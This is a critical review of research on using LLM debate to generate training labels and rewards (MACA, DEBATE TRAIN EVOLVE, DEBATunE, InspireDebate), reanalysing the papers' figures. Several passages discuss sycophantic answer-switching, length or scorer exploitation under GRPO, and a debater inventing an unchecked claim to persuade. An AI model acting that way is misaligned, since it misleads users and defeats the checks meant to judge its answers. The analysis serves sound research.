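The comparison with Math-Shepherd is the most useful here because that method relies on extra sampling. After reinforcement learning, debate is ahead by 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. When the reward models only check answers, debate is 6.1 points behind and comes last. Zhang and Xiong attribute their result to feedback on each step, but Math-Shepherd also provides that. A reward model can be poor at checking answers and still be useful in training, perhaps because it is hard to exploit, but they did not investigate this.

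Qwen2.5-14B, which played the debaters, is also larger and newer than LLaMA-3-8B, the model being trained. LLaMA-3-8B may just have learned from the larger model's arguments, in which case any other way of passing on that model's knowledge might have worked too. To rule this out, Zhang and Xiong would have needed labels that Qwen2.5-14B produced without a debate. They did test LLaMA-3-8B and three other models with an untrained debate as the checker, and training the debate on the labels added 0.5 to 1.6 points. The labels therefore carry some useful information, whether it comes from the debate or from the larger model.

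### Helping a weaker model to annotate

Another way to study how people might supervise more capable systems is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measure how far it surpasses its teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a debate to help the weak model.

In the experiment, the strong model is Qwen-14B and the weak one is Qwen-7B. Each item is a question with a proposed answer, and the label records whether the answer is correct. The procedure has three stages:

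1. Two copies of the strong model debate the proposed answer for three turns, one on each side.
2. The weak model trains on the questions and debate transcripts, with the true labels as targets. Four versions of it learn from four different sets of debates.
3. The four weak models label new data, and a strong model trains on the average of their predictions.

The debaters never decide a label. They provide arguments that help the weak model learn to judge answers, and true labels are still necessary for its half of the data. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves,

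$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}},$$

where "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels, "weak" is that of the weak model without debates, and "ceiling" is that of the strong model trained on true labels. On SciQ, a set of science questions, these are 92.6, 90.0 and 93.4, so the student recovers $2.6/3.4$, or 76.5%, of the gap. Without a debate, it recovers 44.1%.

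Percentages of a small gap look impressive, so it helps to see the accuracies themselves.

| Training of the strong model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| One weak model, one debate per item | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Four weak models, same debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Four weak models, different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
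| True labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

A single debate per item added 0.2 points on three tasks and nothing on the fourth. Averaging four weak models that had read the same debate added little more, and most of the improvement appeared only when the four models read different debates. The effect therefore depends heavily on sampling extra debates. The paper reports that the method recovers 70% of the gap on AnthropicHH, but half of the items there are correct and even the strong model trained on true labels scores 50.8%, so both ends of the gap are near chance.

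*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also compares debate with consultancy, as Khan and colleagues did, and with market-making, in which a single model argues against the weak model's current prediction. On SciQ, these two methods recovered 44.1% and 47.1% of the gap, about the same as no help, and debate beat both on every task. This is evidence that something in the debates was useful. But each of the other methods provides one argument for one side, while a debate provides three turns and covers both sides. Two separate arguments, one for each answer and with no rebuttals, would have been a closer match. If they had worked as well as debate, the benefit would have come from seeing both sides rather than from the debate itself.

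Accuracy fell when debates ran past three turns on the two tasks where the experiment varied their length, apparently because Qwen-14B had trouble with long transcripts. The two models are close in size, so the results may not hold when the debater is much stronger than the annotator.

### Checking labels that people wrote

Human annotations contain mistakes too. *Towards Robust Argumentative Essay Understanding via TIDE* (Yin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to decide which human labels a system should learn from. TIDE improves the written criteria that a model follows when, for example, it scores students' essays from 1 to 5, without changing the model's weights.

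One model, the Guider, drafts the criteria, and another, the Solver, uses them to score a small batch of essays. In the main experiments both are DeepSeek-R1. TIDE picks the essay where the Solver's score is furthest from the human one. A judge then reads the Solver's explanation for its score alongside a model-written explanation for the human score. If the explanation for the human score is more convincing, the Guider writes one or more revised sets of criteria, and TIDE keeps the one with the smallest error on the batch. If the Solver's explanation wins, TIDE treats the human score as doubtful and leaves the criteria alone. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite rule, but the algorithm and the discussion of the results fit this one.)

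Yin and colleagues tested essay scoring with and without the debate. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the error. Giving a 2 to an essay that deserves a 5 carries nine times the penalty of giving it a 4. The table shows kappa multiplied by 100.

| Revised criteria to choose from | No debate | Debate |
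|---|---|---|
| One | 24.17 | 38.14 |
| Two | 38.31 | 45.64 |

When the Guider wrote one revision, adding the debate improved the score by about 14 points. Writing a second revision without a debate improved it by about as much, and doing both worked better than either alone. The gain on essay scoring doesn't seem to come from using more tokens, since TIDE used 1.08 million there and the basic method used 2.27 million. Rejecting a human score saves the tokens needed to revise the criteria.

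In Yin and colleagues' debates, however, each side gives only one explanation and neither answers the other, so the judge is just comparing two explanations. Filtering the human scores helped in the experiment, but a single model asked whether each score looked plausible might have filtered them just as well. On the two harder tasks, labelling the parts of an argument and the relations between them, the Solver won only five and two debates in 240 iterations. Debate therefore removed very few human labels on these tasks, so it can't explain much of TIDE's improvement on them.

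The filter can also reject too much, because a model that argues well for its own scores can persuade the judge to throw out correct human scores. When the Guider wrote four revisions at a time for essay scoring, the Solver eventually won more debates than the human scores did. Agreement with human scorers fell from 29.21 at iteration 180, around when this happened, to 21.85 at iteration 300. Yin and colleagues suggest that the Solver's high win rate may have kept the system from improving.

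## Rewarding agreement with a debate's consensus

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a reference answer for every question. In 2025 two research groups trained models on questions without known answers by using a debate's consensus label, $\hat{a}$, as the reference. DebateGPT had already used debated answers as training examples to imitate. A reward can also score solutions that no debater wrote.

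### Training on the majority's side

In *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) present Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), a method meant to make a model give the same answer each time it attempts a question. They expected this consistency to improve accuracy.

In MACA, three copies of a small model first debate collaboratively for two rounds. The method then splits the second-round solutions into a majority group, which shares the most common answer, and a minority group. Samanta and colleagues applied SFT, GRPO and DPO to this split. DPO pairs every majority solution with every minority one, so a debate that ends two to one gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ pairs. They also tried KTO, which can use unanimous debates, unlike DPO, because it learns from single texts marked as good or bad.

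A two-to-one majority among small models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, and many debates have no majority at all. When three untrained copies of Qwen-2B debated grade-school problems from GSM8K, all three agreed in only 13.4% of debates. In 45.6%, no two agreed, so the consensus answer was picked at random.

Samanta and colleagues also checked 742 problems across several models and datasets and found that 68.0% of majority solutions and 28.1% of minority solutions were correct. When a minority solution is correct, the majority must be wrong, so DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong solution. Majority status still predicted correctness better than the models' own confidence did, since 51.5% of high-confidence solutions were correct, compared with 33.2% of low-confidence ones.

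The main experiments used four models, each with two to eight billion parameters, and 1,500 training questions from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when one copy of a model answers alone.

| Model | Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen-2B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
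| Llama-3B | MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3B | GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4B | MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Phi-4B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-8B | MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |

SFT helped little and sometimes made the models worse. DPO or KTO gave the best result in 10 of 12 cases, which include a third dataset, MathQA, made up of multiple-choice mathematics questions. The exceptions were Phi-4B on MATH and MathQA, where only GRPO helped much. The trained copies were also more accurate when they debated. For Llama-8B on MATH, the accuracy of the final vote rose from 32.80% to 59.67%.

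### Finishing within 256 tokens

All of these answers were limited to 256 tokens, or under 200 words, which is tight for a competition problem. Untrained Qwen-2B ran out of space on 82.8% of MATH problems. An answer that runs out of space has no final result, so it is marked wrong in the test. In a debate, it can't match the consensus, so it falls into the minority group, and training then steers the model away from long solutions.

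A model could therefore improve a lot just by learning to be brief. Samanta and colleagues tried to separate this effect from better reasoning. They estimated that finishing answers within the limit accounted for no more than 31% of the gain on any test and close to zero on most. Their tests with a longer limit are hard to reconcile with that estimate. They trained two models on all three mathematics datasets under the 256-token limit, then tested them with both 256 and 512 tokens.

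| Model | Test | Untrained, 256 | Trained, 256 | Untrained, 512 | Trained, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2B | GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-2B | MathQA | 7.4 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3B | MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3B | GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3B | MathQA | 24.6 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 54.2 |

Doubling the token limit from 256 to 512 raised the untrained Llama-3B's MATH score by 28.8 points, more than the 21.2 points that training added at the 256-token limit. With 512 tokens for both versions, the gain from training fell to 6.4 points on MATH and disappeared on GSM8K. Yet by the estimate, finishing accounts for only 0.2 points of Llama-3B's improvement on each test. Qwen-2B kept much more of its gains at the higher limit.

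Samanta and colleagues also ran three tests with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no answer reached. Qwen-2B still gained 22.4 points on GSM8K, compared with 26.8 under the tight limit, and Llama-3B gained 15.0 on MathQA, compared with 16.7. On MATH, Qwen-2B's gain fell from 15.2 points to 6.3. So training on consensus seems to improve reasoning in some cases. But the tests did not include Llama-3B on MATH and GSM8K, where most or all of the gain had disappeared at 512 tokens, or Llama-8B, which had the largest gains on MATH.

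One reason to doubt the Llama-8B result is that, before training, the model did worse on MATH than the smaller Llama-3B. This suggests that the 256-token limit kept it from showing much of its ability. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, the other 2025 study of consensus rewards, measured an untrained Llama-3.1-8B at 46.7% on MATH and 81.7% on GSM8K. After MACA training, Llama-8B reached 46.0% and 77.4%. The two studies used different test questions and settings, so the comparison is rough, but training may mostly have taught the model to solve problems within 256 tokens that it could already solve at greater length. That would still be useful to a developer who wants short answers.

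Some of the other gains come partly from better answer formatting. The test program accepts only answers inside a particular box command, so it marks "The answer is A" as wrong even when A is correct. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Qwen-2B improved by 59.6 points after training on mathematics, and 38.2 of those points came from better formatting.

Samanta and colleagues also report that training raised Qwen-2B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.4% to 16.7%. They present this 16.3-point gain as evidence that the training carries over to new subjects, but random guessing among four options would score 25%. The model learned to give readable answers more often, and the gain is almost no evidence about its knowledge of science.

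### Debate against a vote in the first round

The token limit affects every method in these experiments, so its effect doesn't show whether debate is a better source of labels than a plain vote. To test that, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the first round alone, before any copy had read another's solution. The table gives the change in single-answer accuracy, in percentage points, when both versions use DPO.

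| Model | MATH, first-round vote | MATH, debate | GSM8K, first-round vote | GSM8K, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | +2.3 | +16.7 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama-3B | +3.4 | +12.5 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi-4B | +0.1 | +6.9 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama-8B | +3.7 | +17.1 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

Debate does better in all eight cases, often by a wide margin. This is stronger evidence for debate as a source of training data than any of the annotation studies provide, because both conditions use the same model, questions and loss.

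The debate version uses more computation, however. Samanta and colleagues report that it took between 0.73 and 1.68 GPU-hours in total, and the first-round version between 0.075 and 0.58. The first-round vote has three answers, while a debate among three copies over two rounds can use as many tokens as ten independent answers. A vote among ten would give a more reliable label and many more pairs (a split of six to four gives 24), but the researchers did not test this.

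It is also unclear why the debate data was better. More accurate solutions can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-8B's average accuracy on MATH was 22.9% in the first round and 22.5% in the second. The debate version also kept the other copies' solutions in the prompt during training. Removing them improved Llama-8B's single answers on MATH from 46.4% to 49.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the vote after a debate from 60.8% to 57.2%. Including these solutions therefore seems to teach a model to use its peers' work, which is the main aim of a later method called Self-Debate RL. The remaining possible explanation is the second-round texts themselves. Perhaps they differ from one another in more instructive ways, or more of the majority's solutions are short and complete.

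Samanta and colleagues also trained with GRPO on first-round votes, and the results varied widely between models. Qwen-2B gained 24.5 points on GSM8K, slightly more than with debate and DPO, but Llama-3B lost 22.3 and Llama-8B lost 13.5. The votes may not be the only cause, since GRPO on the debate's consensus also made Llama-3B worse on GSM8K.

### Debate, Train, Evolve

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* uses GRPO as its main method and tries to improve the debate before training on it. Small models often gave up a correct answer after reading a confident wrong one. An earlier version of the paper counts switching to a peer's incorrect answer as sycophancy if the agent adds no new reasoning.

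The remedy is a prompt called Reflect-Critique-Refine. Each agent looks for errors in its own solution, criticises two of its peers' solutions, and may change its answer only if it adds at least one new step. On GSM-Plus, a harder test made from altered GSM8K problems, this cut the sycophancy rate from 0.28 to 0.13. Debates with this prompt were also 3.7 points more accurate there, on average, than debates with Du and colleagues' prompt. The template printed in the paper is looser than this description. Agents are told to find errors and then defend, correct or switch their answer with an explanation, but the template doesn't set a number of critiques or require a new step.

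Once the agents agree, or reach the last round and vote, the consensus enters the reward for a new answer $y$:

$$r = 2 \cdot [\,y = \hat{a}\,] + 0.5 \cdot f(y) + 0.5 \cdot e^{-|y|/120}.$$

The square bracket is 1 if the answer matches the consensus and 0 otherwise, $f(y)$ checks the required layout, and $|y|$ is the length in tokens. A matching answer of 120 tokens in the right layout earns $2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.68$. A non-matching answer of 30 tokens, also in the right layout, earns $0 + 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89$, so a model can't make up for a mismatch by being brief.

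GRPO, however, compares answers only within a group, here of eight. If none of the eight matches the consensus, their rewards differ only by layout and length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in length into large advantages. The model then learns to write shorter answers even though they disagree with the consensus. It is uncertain how much this problem mattered here, because the paper's appendix describes a reward with no length term and extra bonuses for numerical answers and correct tags. Pulici and colleagues avoided a similar problem by withholding their brevity bonus from wrong answers.

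This reward uses only the debate's final answer, so a vote that reached the same answer would train the model in the same way. The obvious control is therefore a model trained on labels from a vote, but the paper doesn't report one.

It reports that removing every training question on which the agents had agreed from the start lowered accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 4.4 points across three Qwen models. Part of the drop may come from having fewer questions, but much of the useful training data evidently needed no debate.

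The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after one round of debate and training. The conference version of the paper added MATH and GPQA and left the other figures unchanged. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | +10.3 | +13.9 | +7.1 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +2.0 | +7.8 | +5.7 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
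| Qwen-2.5-7B | −2.4 | +6.1 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +0.9 | +7.1 | +3.9 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.5 | +8.1 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.1 | +10.6 | +2.7 | +8.9 | +6.6 |

The paper reports a loss for Qwen-2.5-3B on ARC-Challenge, but the accuracies it lists rise from 83.53% before training to 83.95% after. On GSM-Plus, the average gain is 8.9 points. A single trained model also beat the three-agent debate on that test by an average of 2.4 points, so developers can drop the debate after training without losing accuracy.

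These are mostly the best results from six training settings, which varied the sampling temperature and the number of steps. The full results suggest that the gain on GSM-Plus is fairly dependable, since 32 of the 36 combinations of model and setting beat the untrained model. On GSM8K, only 17 of 36 did. Some runs collapsed, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 72.6% to 2.7% and Llama-3.1-8B from 81.7% to 0.15%. Without true answers to test against, a developer would have trouble telling which setting had worked. For two models, the headline figures on GSM-Plus are 0.4 and 3.0 points higher than the best in the full results.

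The improved model can rejoin the debate to produce new, and in principle better, labels for another round of training. A second round brought little, however, and small models got worse. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's best score on GSM-Plus fell from 55.9% to 50.1%, still above its initial 42.0%. The model drifted much further from its previous version when sampling was more random, with a KL divergence of 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.19 at 0.4. The lower temperature prevented most of the decline in score. Repetition worked better for MACA, whose second and third rounds typically added one to three points, with occasional dips.

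SFT was the weakest way to use a consensus in both studies, but the best method differed. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 47.3% on GSM-Plus with SFT, 51.3% with DPO and 55.9% with GRPO, whereas DPO usually beat GRPO in MACA. Training budgets may explain part of the difference. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* ran GRPO for up to 10,000 steps, and one round took about 68 hours on a single GPU for a seven-billion-parameter model.

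*Latent Agents* (2026) also aims to get the benefit of a debate from a single model. It distils debates into the model in two training stages, which cuts token use by up to 93%.

### When the majority shares a mistake

The main objection to all of these methods is that a consensus can be wrong, and that copies of one model are likely to be wrong together. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), give a mathematical account of how this happens. They assume that a model first infers a "concept" $\theta$ behind a question, roughly a way of understanding it, and then answers according to that concept. In a debate, the model infers the concept from the question $x$ and from the previous answers $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

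$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

The question contributes one factor to this product, and each answer contributes another. In the bakery example, suppose that a model given only the question assigns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the right understanding over the one that overlooks the burnt rolls. Suppose also that a solution ending in 42 is three times as likely under the wrong understanding. After one such solution the odds are 4 to 3, and after two they are 4 to 9. The model now assigns the wrong understanding a higher probability, although it has received no new facts about the rolls.

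Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical models grows, the debate settles on one concept. If enough answers share a concept, it outweighs the question in determining later answers. The debate's expected accuracy falls as more of the models share a misconception. Adding different models may not help much, because they have probably learned from similar data and picked up the same misconception.

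The first two results hold in the limit of very many answers, while MACA uses three copies, so the results describe a tendency and don't predict how a particular debate will end. Estornell and Liu also tested this tendency directly by showing models 11 previous answers and varying how many of the 11 matched a chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

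Their debates among six copies of GPT-3.5 suggest that the danger depends on the task. Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, which is within the margin of error. Usually only one copy makes a particular calculation error, so the others can correct it, but all the copies are likely to have learned the same popular myth. The contrast was much weaker for the three other models, which gained between 2 and 8 points on arithmetic and between 2 and 5 on TruthfulQA.

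MACA's results seem at first to contradict the objection. Samanta and colleagues repeated their training with true labels in place of the consensus, using four models, four training methods and two datasets. Consensus labels gave higher single-answer accuracy in 17 of the 32 comparisons. It is surprising that true labels did not help more if a third of the majority's solutions are wrong.

Some of this comes from how the true labels were used in training. Training on them with KTO cut Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3% to 27.3%. The training was probably unstable, since correct labels are unlikely to be harmful and the same combination improved the model in another set of runs. True labels may also have supplied less data for DPO, because a debate in which every copy is wrong has no correct solution to prefer. GRPO gives a cleaner comparison, because the model writes new solutions and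 only the reference answer differs. True labels did better in six of the eight GRPO comparisons, but their average advantage across all eight was only 1.7 points.

A debate printed by Samanta and colleagues may help to explain why wrong labels did so little damage. The problem describes a driver who has used 4 gallons over 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank, so she can drive 300 miles on a full tank. Two of the three copies answered 48, and that was the consensus. One of the two had correctly worked out 25 miles per gallon, but then converted it in a way that made no sense. After training, all three copies answered 300.

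An error like this comes from confusion, and the model is unlikely to repeat it in the same form on other problems. Wrong labels of this kind push the weights in many different directions, while correct labels keep reinforcing the same methods, so the correct labels can have the larger overall effect. A shared misconception would push the weights in the same direction every time it came up.

The comparison with true labels covers GSM8K and MATH, and a smaller set of runs adds MathQA. In those runs, Samanta and colleagues also tested the models on science and common-sense questions, but all the training questions were mathematical. Neither 2025 study included training on the consensus about questions like those in TruthfulQA, where most copies of a model may start with the same false answer.

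After MACA training, the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, and accuracy rose too. But training on a shared misconception would also raise agreement, and without true answers a developer would find it hard to tell which had happened.

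## Fine-tuning on debates to argue an assigned side

Training on a consensus requires the debaters to agree. On a question such as whether organ donation should be mandatory, they may never agree, and a developer may not want them to. DEBATunE, a method from Li and colleagues, keeps two debaters on opposite sides throughout the debate and trains a model to write arguments like theirs.

Li and colleagues wanted a model that would argue for whichever side the user chose, because existing models could fail to do so. When they asked Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, to argue against mandatory organ donation for a user with religious objections, it instead tried to convince the user that donation was good.

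### From a topic to a training text

The dataset has 710 topics, all of which people can reasonably argue both ways, and 80 of them are kept for testing. Each topic has a positive stance, which agrees with it, and a negative stance. GPT-3.5 wrote five one-sentence "seed" arguments for each stance. The debate then turns a seed argument into a full statement:

1. One copy of GPT-3.5 receives the topic, a stance and a seed argument, and writes a statement in support.
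2. A second copy, which holds the opposite stance, looks for flaws in the statement, asks questions and gives evidence against it.
3. The first copy answers and revises its statement, and the second attacks again.
4. After two rounds, the first copy rereads the whole exchange and writes a concluding statement.

Only the concluding statement becomes training data. The full dataset has $710 \times 2 \times 5 = 7{,}100$ of these statements, but by default training uses only the 630 training topics and three seed arguments per stance, which makes 3,780 examples.

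Training is ordinary SFT. For topic $t$ and seed argument $a$, with $s$ as the concluding statement and plus and minus signs for the two stances, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\log \pi_\theta\big(s^{+}_{t,i}\mid t,+,a^{+}_{t,i}\big)+\log \pi_\theta\big(s^{-}_{t,i}\mid t,-,a^{-}_{t,i}\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of topics and $k$ the number of seed arguments per stance. The prompt leaves out the debate, so the model learns to write in one attempt what the debater wrote after two rounds of attack. Each topic supplies equally many statements for both sides, so training shouldn't push the model towards either opinion.

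DEBATunE trains a model on concluding statements from debates that nobody judges, so the model can't learn from which side won. A statement becomes training data whether or not it answers the opponent's objections, and the training doesn't use any measure of whether readers changed their minds. Estornell and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe "Li et al. (2024b)", which their reference list shows is DEBATunE, as training models to win debates against other models. Other researchers have trained debaters on a judge's choice of winner, and Kenton and colleagues note that those debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

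### Keeping to a side and writing well

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure two things. For response quality, it compares the responses of two models and scores each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail together. The results of 160 comparisons are combined as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}} + 1,$$

so 1 means that the two models are level, 0 that the tested model always loses and 2 that it always wins.

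The other measure, "controversy controllability", is how well a model keeps to its assigned side. GPT-4 reads a response without being told which side the model had to take and estimates what percentages of it support and oppose the topic. Ideally, all of it falls on the assigned side. Controllability is the share of responses that pass this test, averaged over the two stances. In the table, quality is relative to DEBATunE-7B and the other columns are percentages.

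| Model | Quality | Keeps to "for" | Keeps to "against" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATunE-7B | 1.00 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| DEBATunE-13B | 1.17 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.79 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Zephyr-7B Beta | 0.67 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 83.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.19 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.12 | 19.6 | 42.9 | 31.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.03 | 93.8 | 88.3 | 91.0 |

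Alpaca's results show why both measures are necessary. It kept to its assigned side better than any other existing model but wrote the worst responses, because it tended to repeat the seed argument and add little. LLaMA2-Chat often refused to take a side or took a middle position.

People then checked 100 responses from each model and accepted 87 from DEBATunE-7B and 40 from Vicuna-7B. Most of this gap comes from how Li and colleagues chose the responses. They included every response that GPT-4 had failed and filled the rest of each sample with ones it had passed. The controllability scores imply that GPT-4 failed 15 of DEBATunE's 480 test responses and 73 of Vicuna's, so the Vicuna sample contained far more suspected failures.

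People rejected 11 responses in the first sample and 53 in the second. If GPT-4 had also failed nearly all of these, people agreed with about 73% of its fail verdicts for both models, and the true failure rates would be nearer 2% for DEBATunE and 11% for Vicuna. The human study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 treated the two models alike, but it greatly exaggerates the difference in their failure rates.

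### How much the debate adds

Li and colleagues also trained a model on responses that GPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics without a debate. Few of the annotation studies include such a control. Quality here is measured relative to Vicuna-7B.

| Training data | Quality | Keeps to "for" | Keeps to "against" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate, 3 arguments | 1.64 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| 1 round, 3 arguments | 1.79 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
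| 2 rounds, 3 arguments | 1.81 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| 3 rounds, 3 arguments | 1.79 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 rounds, 1 argument | 1.82 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 93.3 |
| 2 rounds, 5 arguments | 1.80 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Most of the improvement in quality over Vicuna came without any debate. Debate mainly helped the model keep to the negative side, raising the pass rate there from 81.3% to 97.9%. A single round produced most of that gain.

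The default of two rounds and three arguments scored highest on controllability, but the evidence that it is the best setting is weak. Two rounds beat three by only two responses out of 480. Going from three arguments to five lowered the score by 3.6 points, although there is no obvious reason why more examples of the same kind would do harm. If chance can move the score that much, the table can't show which number of rounds is best. The gap between debate and no debate is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

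It is less clear that the opponent caused the gap. A statement from a two-round debate takes five calls to GPT-3.5, while the control takes one. In the experiment by Arif and colleagues, a model improved its answers substantially just by reviewing its own work, which may also have happened here. The debate instructions also tell each copy to stick to its stance, which could account for part of the gain on the negative side. A fairer control would have given one copy the same instruction and several chances to revise.

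### Training on scored debates

SFT trains a model to imitate every concluding statement equally. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added DPO, which trains the model to prefer some arguments over others. It reused DEBATunE's 710 topics, using 100 for SFT, 510 for DPO and 100 for testing.

The SFT stage uses examples from GPT-4o to teach a small open model to write out its reasoning and then an argument. This stage also overcomes refusals. Before training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model refused to argue for abandoning marriage. In the DPO stage, the model debates itself, an automatic scorer called InspireScore rates the responses, and the higher-scoring ones become the preferred texts. The finished model also searches the web for evidence when it debates.

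InspireScore averages six scores between 0 and 1. Language models rate emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance directly. For factual accuracy, a model splits the response into separate claims, and the score is the share that web searches support. For logic, a model translates the argument into formal logic and checks what share of the conclusions follow from the premises. The first four scores, which measure presentation, therefore make up two thirds of the total.

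The scorer that chose the training pairs also judged the final debates, so a model could have done well by learning the scorer's quirks. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by having people rate the debates on the same six points.

| Model | InspireScore before | InspireScore after | Human rating before | Human rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.416 | 0.735 | 0.431 | 0.736 |
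| LLaMA-8B | 0.393 | 0.732 | 0.383 | 0.737 |
| Phi-3.6B | 0.510 | 0.769 | 0.551 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R8B | 0.623 | 0.818 | 0.584 | 0.826 |

The human ratings rose about as much as the automatic ones, so the models did not simply learn to exploit the scorer. The best model came close to GPT-4o-mini, which people rated at 0.835.

But only part of the improvement came from training on debates. With SFT and web search but no DPO, LLaMA-8B reached 0.649. GPT-4o wrote the arguments used for SFT, with no opponent involved. DPO on the self-debates added the remaining 0.083, about a quarter of the total gain. Wang and colleagues did not test whether pairs of arguments written without a debate would have worked as well.

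They tested using only one of the six scores to choose the preferred texts. All the rows below include SFT and web search.

| What picks the preferred text | Presentation | Facts and logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.652 | 0.643 | 0.649 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.670 | 0.650 | 0.663 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.563 | 0.615 | 0.580 |
| Logic | 0.485 | 0.655 | 0.542 |
| All six | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.732 |

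Selecting for factual accuracy lowered even the combined score for facts and logic, while selecting for emotional appeal raised it slightly. Wang and colleagues count factual accuracy and logic among the most effective rewards, but these totals contradict that. One possible reason for the drop is that the factual score is unreliable. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.23, the lowest of the six scores, compared with 0.45 for emotional appeal. The table gives only one result per setting, so small differences mean little, but it gives no evidence that rewarding accuracy this way produces a more accurate debater.

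### Arguing well, persuading and being right

Keeping to a side is the easiest of these skills to define. *R-Debater* (2025), which describes a system for generating debate speeches, requires every turn to support the speaker's stance or rebut the opposing one. Checking this rule doesn't require knowing which side is right or whether anyone would find the turn convincing.

Suppose a model has to defend 42 in the bakery example, where the right answer is 36 because six of the 42 rolls burned. It could write one of three statements for a customer who believes the answer is 36:

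- "There are 42 good rolls, because all 42 rolls are good."
- A careful argument that a roll with a dark crust is still edible, and that "good" should therefore include it.
- "The baker inspected the six rolls afterwards and found that none had burned."

All three keep to the assigned side, and the answer is wrong in every case. A grader would probably prefer the second, which at least gives reasons, but the customer might reject its definition of "good". The third is made up, with no support, but it could change the customer's mind because the customer can't check it.

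Arguments that graders rate highly do not always win real debates, either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The debaters won more often when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

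The two results come from different judges, which may explain some of the conflict. When both debaters spoke simultaneously, Haiku also chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which debater argued for it. If Haiku shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending their own views, even without arguing better for them.

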